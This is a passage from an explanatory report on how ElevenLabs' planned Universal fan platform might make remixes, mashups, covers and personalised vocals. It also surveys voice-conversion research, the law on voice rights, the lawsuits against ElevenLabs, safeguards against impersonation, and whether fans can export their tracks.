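ElevenLabs has not published the new platform's design. In the announcement, Hinkle promised remixes, mashups and new interpretations but did not explain how the software will make them. But researchers have described workable methods for all three, and ElevenLabs already sells tools that do part of the work.

The features differ in how much of the original recording they keep. A remix usually keeps one or more layers, such as the vocal, and a mashup combines layers from at least two recordings. A new interpretation can replace every recorded sound and keep only the melody, chords and words.

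### How models generate audio

A digital recording stores tens of thousands of numbers for every second of sound. Predicting them one by one would be very slow, so most music models work on a compressed version. An encoder turns the recording into a much shorter sequence, the model produces new sequences of the same kind, and a decoder turns those back into sound.

Some models compress music into tokens, which are entries from a fixed table, much as a text generator works with a fixed vocabulary. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the figures for MusicGen, a model Meta released in 2023. For each second of audio, its encoder takes in 32,000 numbers and produces 50 frames of four tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. The first token in a frame gives a rough version of the sound and the other three correct it. Thirty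 seconds of music therefore takes 6,000 tokens instead of 960,000 numbers. MusicGen predicts the tokens from the beginning of the track to the end, basing each prediction on the user's request and the tokens so far.

Other models use latent vectors, which are lists of numbers that can take any value. Many of these models generate music by diffusion. They start with random noise for the whole excerpt and remove a little at each step until the vectors describe plausible music. In a closely related method called flow matching, the model estimates which way to move the noise at each step. A longer song doesn't need more steps, but each step takes more computation.

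Modrzejewski and colleagues cite one comparison that used the same training data and model architecture for both approaches and found neither clearly better. Newer systems often combine them, using a token model to plan the song and a diffusion or flow model to produce the detailed sound.

Developers also have to decide whether to represent the singer and the band together or separately. *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that tokens for the full mix keep voice and instruments coordinated but blur the detail of each. Its system predicts tokens for the mix first, then separate tokens for the vocal and the accompaniment.

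Some models can regenerate one part of a track, a technique called inpainting. To replace the second verse, for example, the software hides the tokens or vectors for that verse and generates new ones that fit the music on either side. A fan could use this to rework a chorus and keep the rest of the song.

Compression loses some detail, particularly in the high frequencies and the stereo image, so a service that wanted to keep a famous vocal intact would do better to leave it as ordinary audio and generate only the parts around it.

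### Remixes

A fan might want to turn a rock ballad into a drum-and-bass track but keep the singer. Given the recording and a short instruction, the software would first separate the recording into stems, which are layers such as vocals, drums, bass and everything else. It would then discard the drums and bass, generate new ones that fit the vocal, and mix the result into a new recording in which the original vocal performance is still audible. Universal may hold the separate studio tracks for some songs, which would make separation unnecessary, but the companies have not said whether ElevenLabs will get them.

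Separation is difficult because a finished recording combines all the instruments, and many different sets of stems could produce the same sound. Neural separators learn which set is most likely by training on songs for which developers have both the finished mix and the true stems. *Beyond SDR* (Ding, 2026) tested four open separators on 50 songs and compared their output with the true stems.

Separation quality is usually measured by the signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the energy of the true stem with the energy of the error, in decibels. For vocals, the median rose from 6.35 decibels for Spleeter, released in 2019, to 10.87 for SCNet-XL, released in 2024, so the error fell from roughly 23% of the true vocal's energy to about 8%. The vocals that newer separators extract still aren't as clean as a studio track.

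Separators with similar scores can also fail in different ways. SCNet-XL and another recent separator, BS-Roformer, scored within 0.05 decibels of each other on drums, but BS-Roformer distorted the sharp start of each drum hit about twice as much. It removed more of the other instruments but added more artefacts. The sound of the drum hits also changed with the length of the clip Ding supplied, so two fans who selected different amounts of a song could get slightly different drums from the same passage. A platform could avoid this by separating each song once and storing the stems.

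Ding measured the audio but did not run a listening test, so it is unclear how many of these faults fans would notice. New drums in a remix might cover a faint cymbal left in the vocal stem, but if the fan changed the rhythm, traces of the old drums could clash with the new ones.

Software can then generate the missing parts one at a time. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe Diff-A-Riff, which generates one accompaniment track to match the rest of the mix and a text description. Its developers trained it on about 12,000 licensed recordings, far fewer than the tens of millions that Suno described in court. It could generate 95 seconds of audio in eight seconds on an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. This suggests that software trained on licensed recordings can do this kind of remixing quickly, although generating one instrument is easier than generating a whole song.

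Software can also edit the full recording without separating it into parts. Developers can train a model on examples that each contain a recording, an instruction and the edited result. They can also run an existing generator in reverse to calculate the starting noise that would have produced the recording, then generate from that noise with a new instruction. Both methods can change a song's genre or instruments, but they may also alter things the fan wanted to keep. In the second method, errors also build up during the reverse calculation.

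Modrzejewski and colleagues conclude that the published results can't be used to rank editing methods, because most papers use their own measures of success. Separation has a practical advantage for a fan platform, because the singer's stem stays the same even if the new drums turn out badly.

### Mashups

A mashup starts with the same separation, but the software also has to make two performances fit together. *AutoMashup* (Delabaere, Miqueu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that does this. It separates each song's vocals from the rest and estimates its tempo, beats, key and sections. It then uses one song as the base, changes the speed and pitch of the other to match, and lines up verse with verse and chorus with chorus. The result is a single track, typically with one song's vocals over the other's instruments.

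Suppose a fan wants to put a vocal at 120 beats a minute in A minor over a backing track at 100 beats a minute in C minor. A beat lasts 0.5 seconds in the vocal and 0.6 in the backing track, so the software has to make the vocal 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as long. A three-minute vocal will then last three minutes and 36 seconds.

The vocal also has to move from A to C, which is three semitones higher. Frequency doubles every twelve semitones, so raising a note by three multiplies its frequency by 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. An A at 440 hertz becomes a C at about 523 hertz.

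Slowing the recording down like a record on a turntable would give the right length but lower the pitch by about 3.2 semitones, and the fan needs the pitch raised by three. The software therefore has to change length and pitch independently, typically by analysing the sound in short overlapping slices, spreading them over a longer time and adjusting their frequencies.

Large pitch changes can smear consonants or make a voice sound unnaturally small. Delabaere and colleagues chose test songs in keys close to C partly to limit these artefacts. The fan could also leave the singer's pitch alone and lower the backing track by three semitones, since listeners are often less sensitive to changes in a guitar than in a familiar voice.

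Small errors in the tempo estimate matter too. If the backing track really ran at 101 beats a minute instead of 100, the vocal would be a beat behind after one minute. AutoMashup guards against this by matching the songs' beats and bars as well as their average tempo.

Differences in song structure cause other problems. If a verse in the base song is longer than the matching verse in the other song, AutoMashup repeats the shorter verse to fill the gap. If the other song has no bridge, only the base song plays during that section. AutoMashup doesn't write a transition or cut the bridge, as a producer probably would.

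Even with the right key, tempo and sections, a mashup can sound wrong. Two songs in C minor may have different chord progressions, so a sung note that suited its original chord can clash with the new one. *Modeling the Compatibility of Stem Tracks to Generate Music Mashups* (2021) describes a system that finds stems with suitable keys and tempos and adjusts them to fit a vocal. The system ignores chords, instrumentation and groove, so only some of its mashups are good.

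Software can try to predict which vocals and backing tracks will work together. Delabaere and colleagues used COCOLA, a model that scores how well two stems fit together, on 21 pop songs. Pairing each vocal with the backing tracks of the other 20 songs gives 420 combinations. COCOLA has to score each one separately, which becomes impractical for a large catalogue. As a possible shortcut, the researchers used two general audio models to describe each stem once, then compared the descriptions. The results had almost no correlation with COCOLA's scores (0.05 for one model and −0.02 for the other). A fan platform may not need the shortcut, because it could score only the pair of songs a fan picks.

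The researchers also concluded that song A's vocal may suit song B's backing track even if the reverse combination fails. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from the same two models that failed to predict compatibility and from informal listening to a few mashups. But the conclusion is plausible, because a busy vocal from song A needs a sparse backing track, and song B may have one even if song A doesn't.

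### New interpretations

To reinterpret a song, the software takes a recording and a description of the style the fan wants, such as slow jazz with a female singer. It extracts the melody, the words and sometimes the chords, and gives them to a generator along with the description. The generator produces a new performance of the same song, a task researchers call cover generation. The new singer need not sound like the original, since reproducing a particular voice takes a separate technique called voice conversion.

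*SongEcho* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates covers by adding melody control to ACE-Step, an open model that turns lyrics and a text description into a song. The software estimates the original singer's pitch 100 times a second. Small added components use the pitch at each moment to adjust ACE-Step's internal numbers, which guides the new vocal along the original melody. The team trained only these components. Because copyright limits which songs researchers can share, the team trained them on about 69,000 AI-generated songs from Suno.

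The system in *SongEcho* keeps the contour of the original vocal line and leaves out the changes in timing, vibrato and phrasing that singers bring to a cover. It could not reinterpret a song as freely as Whitney Houston did in her version of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You", which the paper's introduction praises.

Software that follows a song's tune can still get the words wrong. *MPEcho* (Lee, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) retrained SongEcho on Chinese songs and measured an error rate of about 46% in the speech sounds of its vocals. Supplying the timing of each speech sound in the original recording cut the error rate to about 19%. In a test with 25 listeners, the best version scored 3.57 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.92 for melody control alone. But that version matched the original pitch only about 62% of the time, and the system can't produce duets because it handles only one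 singer.

#### YuE2 and its editable score

*YuE2* (2026) describes an open model that writes a score before it generates any sound. Its developers, including the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained it on about 346,000 hours of music. The score is plain text that specifies the tempo, key, chords, melody and sections, and a user can change it before the model generates the audio. The model then predicts 25 tokens a second to fill in musical detail that the score leaves open, and uses flow matching to produce latent vectors, which a decoder turns into stereo audio.

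To make a cover, a separate program called SheetSage2 transcribes an existing recording into a score, which YuE2 then performs in a new style. Fixing the score in advance matters because a style description can affect every stage of YuE2's process, according to *Music Circuit* (2026). If YuE2 wrote its own score, a request for jazz could change the tune as well as the instruments.

The developers tested covers of 948 songs that were not in YuE2's training data. For each song, they transcribed one recording and requested covers in two new styles, taken from other artists' versions. They then used CLEWS, a program that finds different versions of the same song, to search more than 10,000 recordings for matches to each cover. If CLEWS ranked another version of the original song first, the song was presumably still recognisable in the cover. Other automated tools scored how well the covers matched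 the requested style and how musical they were.

| System and input | Right song ranked first | Style match (0–5) | Musicality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YuE2, full score | 71.3% | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| YuE2, score without chords | 67.3% | 4.48 | 5.49 |
| YuE2, no score | 0.3% | 4.84 | 5.69 |
| SongEcho | 48.4% | 4.47 | 3.29 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 2.4% | 4.19 | 3.69 |

YuE2 kept songs recognisable more often than SongEcho or ACE-Step 1.5, a newer version of the model SongEcho is built on. However, the figures depend heavily on which program is used to search for the matching song. A second program, Discogs-VINet, ranked the right song first for only 37.5% of YuE2's full-score covers and 16.6% of SongEcho's. YuE2 still led, but neither program measures whether a fan would recognise the song.

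In the three YuE2 rows, the more closely the model had to follow the original, the less well it matched the new style and the lower its musicality score. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in another song generator. Supplying the melody of every section copied the tune most closely, while supplying one melody for all the verses and one for all the choruses matched the requested style better. ElevenLabs will have to choose a balance between following the original and matching the new style, or let fans set it.

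Transcription adds errors of its own. SheetSage2 scored 82.5 out of 100 for vocal melody on one collection of pop songs and 67.1 on a collection of rock songs. It identified about 65% of chords correctly in jazz recordings, compared with 84% to 90% in two other collections. The generator then performs any wrong notes in the transcribed score. Similar mistakes can affect mashups. SheetSage2 scored only 76 to 78 out of 100 for identifying a song's key, and a wrong key would make mashup software shift a vocal's pitch by the wrong amount. A label could avoid much of this by supplying accurate scores for the songs it licenses.

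The score also allows precise edits. In another test, the developers changed the melody, chords or rhythm in part of a song that YuE2 had composed, and had the model perform it again. It sang 84% of the changed notes at the requested pitch and played about 80% of the changed chords correctly. The melody and harmony elsewhere stayed at least 90% the same. These figures cover only notes and chords. The model generates the sound of the performance anew each time, so a fan who wanted to change one chord under an artist's original vocal would still need the stem-based method.

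#### How good the results sound

YuE2's developers reported no listener ratings for their large cover test, so the best evidence on sound quality comes from original songs. When the same model generated songs with and without a musical score, expert listeners preferred the version with a score 49.3% of the time and the version without one 34.6% of the time. The rest were ties. This suggests that an editable score can improve a song as well as make it easier to control.

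Listeners also compared YuE2 with commercial generators. They preferred it to Suno v4.5, split almost evenly between it and Suno v5, and preferred Suno v6 to it by 59.3% to 31.6%. YuE2 had some advantage in these comparisons, because the developers used automated scores to pick the best of eight attempts at each song but chose from only two for its rivals.

YuE2 scored higher than Suno v6 on the automated measure of overall quality, but listeners rated Suno v6 higher. The musicality figures in the cover test come from the same scoring tool, so they are a weak guide to which covers people would enjoy.

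### What ElevenLabs' existing tools can do

ElevenLabs has two music products with almost the same name. Eleven Music is the song generator it released in August 2025, and ElevenMusic is a consumer app that came later. The company has updated the underlying model twice since. Wieduwilt's *ElevenLabs launches Music v2 with mid-track genre transitions and section-by-section composition* dates Music v2 to 26 May 2026. That date is consistent with Samaa TV's *ElevenLabs unveils Music v2 model with advanced song editing*, which puts nearly ten months between the original model and v2. Music v2.5 followed in September.

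Some tools from the original Eleven Music would be useful for remixing. ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music* describes separating a song into two, four or six stems, and inpainting that can replace a section, change the lyrics or transform the style. The software also returns the exact time of every lyric in a song it generates. If ElevenLabs can do the same for existing recordings, it could use the timings to keep the words in place when it generates a cover, much as Lee and colleagues did with speech sounds.

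Music v2 improved the inpainting and can change genre partway through a song, for example from opera to heavy metal. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* gives a maximum length of five minutes and a price to developers of $0.15 a minute, or 60 cents for a four-minute track. ElevenLabs' own costs are probably well below its prices, but it may still want to limit how many versions each fan can make. If its costs were close to its prices, a fan who made ten four-minute versions a month would cost it about $6, more than a $5 subscription brings in.

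Composer, an editor inside ElevenMusic, lets users edit individual sections of a song. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* dates Composer's release to 25 August 2026, soon after Suno and Google released their own editing tools. According to ElevenLabs' *Composer*, users can start with their own track and change the key, tempo, style or instruments of one section while the rest stays the same. They can also rearrange sections and listen to several takes before choosing one. Offering several takes is a simple way to deal with unreliable models, and it lets a person choose the result, whereas YuE2's developers used automated scores.

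ElevenMusic's remix feature is the closest thing ElevenLabs has to the planned platform. White (2026) explains in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* that users can remix songs by independent artists and turn a track into a different genre. Mulliner lists "reference generation" among the uses of Music v2.5, so the company can already generate new music from an existing track. But ElevenLabs has not explained whether these remixes keep any of the original audio or regenerate everything. On the new platform, that choice would determine whether fans hear the artist's own performance or a newly generated one.

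There is less evidence that ElevenLabs can make mashups. White's list of ElevenMusic's features does not include a tool for combining two songs. ElevenLabs could build one fairly easily from its stem separation and standard software for changing tempo and pitch, but making the results sound good would take more work.

The quality of ElevenLabs' models is also hard to compare with that of others. Mulliner credits Music v2.5 with richer melodies and more natural instruments but gives no test results, and the YuE2 comparison did not include an ElevenLabs model. Fans may also judge the new platform more strictly than they judge ElevenMusic, because most would notice a wrong note in the chorus of a hit they have heard hundreds of times, while in a song by an unfamiliar artist it can pass for a creative choice.

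## Personalised vocals and the use of artists' voices

Fans could make remixes, mashups and new interpretations without imitating anyone's voice. Hinkle's announcement does not define "personalized vocal experiences", but these would probably involve a real person's voice, either the fan's or the artist's. A copyright licence alone would not cover the use of that voice.

### What a personalised vocal could be

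A fan's voice might replace the artist's on a famous recording. The fan would supply a short voice sample, and the software would use it to re-sing the lead vocal. ElevenLabs would need permission to alter the recording and use the composition, but it wouldn't have to imitate the artist. The company would have to check that the sample was the fan's own, because somebody could upload an ex-partner's voicemail or another star's interview.

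The artist might sing something new for the fan, such as the fan's name in a chorus. The name would have to fit the tune, which is difficult if the original line has two notes and the name has four syllables, like Alexandra. The platform would need a model of the artist's singing voice, the artist's consent to use it, and probably the songwriters' consent to the changed words. A spoken greeting before the song would not change the lyrics, but it would still need the artist's consent. An artist who disliked synthetic voices could record a few hundred common first names in a studio.

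A duet might not need a synthetic voice. If the artist's original recording is used for the first verse and the fan sings the second, the software only has to replace the artist's vocal with the fan's in the second verse. But to add a new harmony in the artist's voice under the fan's melody, ElevenLabs needs the same voice model and consent as it does to make that voice sing a name.

The artist's voice would probably excite fans most, but it is also the hardest of these options to get permission for. ElevenLabs could therefore launch with the fan's own voice or simple duets and still deliver what the companies announced.

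### How singing voice conversion works

Voice conversion changes the singer's voice in a recording while keeping the words, melody and timing. Universal used it for a Spanish version of Brenda Lee's "Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree", released in 2024. The singer Leyla Hoyle recorded the Spanish words, and software converted her performance into the voice of the young Lee. Lee, then 79, had approved the project.

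The software came from SoundLabs, which had made an agreement with Universal that June, as We Rave You's *Universal Music Group partners with SoundLabs for AI voice cloning tool* (2024) reports. Under that agreement, Universal's artists can make official models of their own voices. They keep control over ownership and approve the output, according to The Music Universe's *Universal Music Group signs strategic agreement with SoundLabs*. Artists can keep that control fairly easily when the users are their own producers, but it will be harder on a platform for fans.

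Conversion starts with an isolated vocal, which the software may first have to separate from the backing music. The software cuts the vocal into short frames, often about 20 milliseconds long. For each frame, a neural network encodes the speech sound, ideally without information about who is singing. Another program estimates the pitch and usually the loudness. Together, these measurements record the words, the notes and their timing.

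The software also needs a description of the target voice. Developers can train a separate model on clean recordings of one singer, or use a general model that condenses a short sample into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called a speaker embedding. Voices that sound alike get similar numbers. A decoder then combines the embedding with the speech sounds, pitch and loudness of the original performance to produce new audio.

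The decoder learns to do this by rebuilding ordinary recordings. During training, developers give it a singer's speech sounds and pitch along with the singer's embedding, and correct it until its output comes close to the real recording. To convert a voice, they replace the embedding with another person's. This works only if the decoder takes the singer's identity from the embedding. If the description of the speech sounds carries traces of the first singer, the result can sound like a blend of two people.

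The software may also have to move the melody into the artist's range. Suppose a fan sings around 110 hertz and the artist usually sings around 220. Doubling the vocal's frequencies raises the melody by an octave, and it still fits the backing track. If the artist's range is only five semitones higher, the software has to raise both the vocal and the backing track by that amount.

Voice conversion keeps the pitch and timing of the original performance, including any faults. If a fan sings flat, the version in the artist's voice will also be flat unless the software corrects the notes. Converting the artist's recorded vocal into the fan's voice is more flattering, because the fan then seems to sing with a professional's pitch and phrasing.

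Text-to-speech cloning, ElevenLabs' speciality, also uses a sample of the target voice, but it starts from written words instead of a performance. The model sets how long each word lasts and where the voice rises and falls, which suits a spoken greeting. A sung line has to follow specific notes and durations, which the software would have to take from a score or another singer's guide vocal. ElevenLabs' music models already generate singing in invented voices, but neither that nor the company's success with speech shows that it can convincingly copy a particular singer.

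### How convincing converted voices are

*The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025* (Violeta et al., 2025), the best recent comparison of singing systems, evaluated 26 systems with a large online listening test. Listeners judged that the best systems matched the target singer's identity about as well as real recordings of that singer. The systems did less well at reproducing a singing style and sounding natural, particularly with breathy singing, vibrato and slides between notes.

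These weaknesses matter for a platform built on famous singers. In online similarity tests, listeners typically compare two short clips of someone they have never heard of, while a fan may know how a favourite singer slides into a high note. A copy with the right tone but the wrong phrasing could pass such a test and still disappoint fans.

Copies of speech can already fool many people. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested copies made with ElevenLabs' software. Listeners judged a copy and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speakers were not celebrities, so fans might do better with a voice they know well. But the result suggests a platform can't rely on listeners to notice that a singer's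 greeting is synthetic, and would need to label it.

### How the law protects a voice

In the United States, the right of publicity under state law lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Bette Midler had declined to take part in a Ford advertisement that used a song she had recorded, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had a licence for the composition, but a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could still be unlawful under California law.

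Courts have begun to apply similar rules to AI. In his *Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Oetken of the federal court in New York ruled on a suit by two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, against the voice-over company Lovo. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), people who later turned out to be Lovo employees had hired both actors through the freelance site Fiverr. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* reports that the actors alleged Lovo then sold clones of their voices under fictitious names. The judge dismissed most of the copyright claims but let those over publicity rights and breach of contract continue. A singer in the same position would probably do better to sue over identity than over copyright.

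A company can be sued over an AI voice even if no celebrity's name is attached to it. David Greene, a former host at the American broadcaster NPR, sued Google over a voice in NotebookLM, its AI research tool. In October 2026 a California judge rejected Google's early attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026). The ruling shows that an invented singer on a fan platform could cause legal trouble if listeners thought they recognised the voice, though it doesn't establish that Google copied Greene.

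Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is one of the most specific laws on voice imitation. It protects a voice that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether the sound is real or simulated. Anyone who distributes or uses a tool designed mainly to produce a particular person's voice without permission can be liable. A record company with an exclusive contract can also sue on an artist's behalf. Universal could therefore help its artists enforce their rights in Tennessee, but a label's power to sue doesn't by itself mean that the artist has consented to being imitated.

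The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones, as Donaldson (2026) explains. Platforms would also have to remove unauthorised replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. If the Senate and the House don't both pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

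The vote was unanimous, but three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns, and the Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the duties the bill would place on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The bill's rules on licences may matter more for the ElevenLabs platform. The version that senators introduced in 2025 required an adult's licence to be in writing, to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and to last no more than ten years. If those terms survive, consent to "personalized vocal experiences" would probably be too vague.

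Germany protects voices through a general right of personality, which everyone has, famous or not. In August 2025 a Berlin court applied it against a YouTuber who had used an AI voice resembling that of Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German. The court awarded Lehmann €4,000 for two videos, based on what a licence would have cost. This method lets victims claim money without proving that they lost work, but awards of that size may not deter a large company. Since the rules differ so much between countries, ElevenLabs may find it easier to ask artists for one broad written consent than to tailor its voice features to each country.

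### ElevenLabs' licensed voices

ElevenLabs has some experience of getting that consent for its Iconic Marketplace, which has more than 25 voices, including Michael Caine's, according to Music Business Worldwide. The owner of a voice has to approve each commercial use before ElevenLabs generates any audio. Estates make that decision for people who have died, such as the writer Maya Angelou and the mathematician Alan Turing, whose voices are also in the marketplace.

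Approving each use is practical when a company wants Caine to narrate an advertisement, but would be much harder on a fan platform. If 10,000 fans each requested one clip a day and a singer's team spent 30 seconds checking each, a single day's requests would take more than 83 hours to review. ElevenLabs would have to agree general rules with each artist in advance. A singer might allow first names but no other new words, or allow birthday greetings but nothing about politics.

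The marketplace mainly shows that ElevenLabs can find well-known people who will license their voices for speech. Singers may be more reluctant to license their singing, because it is what they sell. New songs performed in a synthetic version of a singer's voice could compete with that singer's next album, while an advertisement read in Caine's synthetic voice does not compete very directly with his films.

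### The Delaware lawsuit

The audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, joined by an author and two other plaintiffs, sued ElevenLabs in Delaware on 29 August 2024 over its default voices. Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024) names the disputed voices as "Bella" and "Adam", which customers could use free of charge.

The two sides told the judge in August 2025 that they had settled after mediation, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025) reported. The site, which tracks AI litigation, called it the first settlement in any of the 48 copyright suits then filed against AI companies. Music Business Worldwide instead dates the settlement to November, when the case formally ended. The judge approved the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with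 Prejudice* (2025) on 6 November. "With prejudice" means that the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again. Each side paid its own legal costs.

The terms are confidential, so the settlement does not establish whether ElevenLabs cloned the narrators' voices. It also produced no ruling that a singer could use against the company.

### The Illinois class action

The seven plaintiffs in the Illinois class action sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Chicago on 11 May 2026. They include the broadcaster Carol Marin and Yohance Lacour, who won a Pulitzer Prize for audio reporting. The suit is one of nine that the same group brought that week, against companies including Amazon, Google and Apple, according to *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026).

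The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act requires a company to give written notice of the purpose and duration, and to get a written release, before it collects a voiceprint (a set of measurements that identifies a person's voice). In Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ElevenLabs did neither and built their voiceprints into its speech models. They argue that the company asked for consent from celebrities in the Iconic Marketplace but not from working professionals.

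The marketplace shows that ElevenLabs knew how to ask for permission, but not that it used these seven people's recordings. The plaintiffs say the company has not publicly identified the speakers in its training data, so they may need its internal records to prove their case.

The court will probably also have to decide whether the models contain voiceprints. A speech model has to capture pitch and tone to imitate people, but its internal numbers might not be enough to identify a particular speaker. Bloomberg Government's *State Privacy Laws Poised to Fight Unauthorized Voice Cloning* argues that cloning software probably uses more detailed features than an AI system that only takes orders, which should help plaintiffs get past an early motion to dismiss. A ruling against Meta in another case may also help them. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from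 that ruling that companies face a real risk if their voice data could identify people, even if they never use it that way.

The act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs say ElevenLabs broke five separate duties, so on their reading each member of the class could receive between $5,000 and $25,000. A class of 10,000 people would be owed $50 million to $250 million. Settlements can be much smaller. Meisel reports that the grocer Whole Foods paid $300,000 to settle a voiceprint case brought by 330 warehouse workers, or about $900 each before any legal fees.

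The plaintiffs also want the court to order ElevenLabs to destroy the speech models or retrain them without the disputed voices. Such an order could affect the Universal platform if ElevenLabs uses one of those models for spoken greetings. It would probably affect remixes and mashups less, because the models named in the complaint's opening pages are all for speech.

ElevenLabs did not respond when Meisel's news service asked for comment, and the case was still open in September. Google and Meta asked judges in late July to dismiss the voice actors' suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In May, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) listed Judge Seeger for both the ElevenLabs case and the related Meta case, so his ruling on Meta's motion may be the next sign of how he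 will treat similar arguments from ElevenLabs.

Musicians have made the same kind of claim against Suno, Google and the developer of Udio. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* cites Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, who says such claims could let plaintiffs avoid the fair-use defence. The claims could also remain valid even if a label has granted a licence, because the act requires a release from the person whose voice it is or that person's authorised representative.

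### Preventing unauthorised imitation

ElevenLabs has dealt with impersonation before. In January 2024, it banned the account behind a fake robocall that used Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to save their votes for November. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) notes that the company's rules allowed clones of public figures if listeners could clearly tell it was parody. A ban prevents further use of the account but does not recall a clip that people have already heard.

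Checking consent before making a clone would be more effective. When Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, ElevenLabs was one of four companies that only asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone a voice. The fan platform could also require fans to read a random sentence aloud and compare that recording with their sample, so that they could not simply upload somebody else's voice. Someone who already had a good clone of another person's voice might still pass the check by having the clone read the sentence.

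ElevenLabs could also compare every uploaded voice with those of known artists and block close matches. This would produce false alarms, because some fans sound like famous singers. If the software made one false match in every 100,000 comparisons, checking each fan against 1,000 artists would wrongly block about 1% of fans, or 10,000 in a million. The platform would need a way for wrongly blocked fans to appeal.

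ElevenLabs could keep the models of artists' voices on its servers and limit what fans can make them sing. Filters would catch obvious insults but miss many hidden meanings, especially in slang or other languages. The company could also put an inaudible watermark in each track to help trace a clip that caused trouble, though editing or re-recording the clip might weaken the mark.

Some of these safeguards create their own privacy problem. To check that a sample belongs to a fan, or that it doesn't match a known singer, the software has to measure what makes the voice distinctive. In Illinois, ElevenLabs would probably need a written release from the fan before checking.

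## Where fans may play and share what they make

Universal and ElevenLabs have not said whether a fan who turns a ballad into a drum-and-bass track on their platform will be allowed to play it in the car, use it in a holiday video or release it on Spotify. In their joint announcement, they promise fans "new ways to co-create" with artists' music, but they do not mention downloads or publishing.

### Closed platforms and open export

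On a closed platform, often called a walled garden, users can play and share tracks only inside the service. A service with open export lets users download tracks and, if its licences allow, upload them to other services.

Fans have the most to lose from a closed platform. Their tracks last only as long as the service does, only its other users can hear them, and nobody can finish a track in different software. But some artists would refuse to take part if remixes could leave the platform. Fans may accept the limits if they couldn't otherwise remix famous songs.

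A closed platform lets artists change their minds about allowing remixes. If a songwriter withdrew permission, ElevenLabs could remove every remix of the song from its own servers within a day, but it could not recall files that fans had already saved or posted. Artists also have less reason to worry that a remix will compete with the original on Spotify or appear in a political video. But they give up some publicity, because a sped-up version that spreads on TikTok can bring new listeners to an old song, while a remix inside a small app mostly reaches existing fans.

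Streaming services have fewer decisions to make when remixes stay on the platform where fans made them. If 50,000 fans each exported a version of the same hit, Spotify or YouTube would have to decide which ones to show in search results, whether each had permission and whom to pay. According to Sir Lucian Grainge, streaming platforms already receive more than 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day.

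However, a closed platform controls only what its own users make, and people who want to publish an imitation can use other software. In September 2026, a fake Eminem song called "I'm Back" spread widely on YouTube (Tangermann, 2026, *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral*). A stronger argument for keeping the Universal platform closed is that its files could be unusually good raw material for misuse, particularly if Universal supplies clean studio vocals.

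ElevenLabs could also choose something in between, such as letting fans post 30-second clips that link back to the platform, or letting artists pick their favourite remixes for an official release. Or it could put the remix tool inside a service that already has a large audience. Deezer, a French streaming service, did this with Remix Lab, where fans rework songs with the artists' consent and artists earn royalties from every stream. *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (Constantin, 2026) dates the launch to June 2026.

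Universal will probably want the new platform to be closed, given Michael Nash's remark about avoiding AI companies that let users take tracks elsewhere. Universal had already shown how determined it was to prevent that when it settled with Udio.

### Udio's change of rules

Before the settlement, Udio's users could type a description of a song, download the result and use it elsewhere. Udio switched off downloads on 29 October 2025, the day the two companies announced the settlement.

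Udio kept its existing product open while it prepared a new one, but added restrictions. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* quotes Universal's description of "creations controlled within a walled garden", with fingerprinting and filtering to help keep them there. Users could no longer upload their songs to streaming services or use them in personal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). The future service would let them listen to music as well as create it, and Universal Music Group (2025) called it a "creation, consumption and streaming experience".

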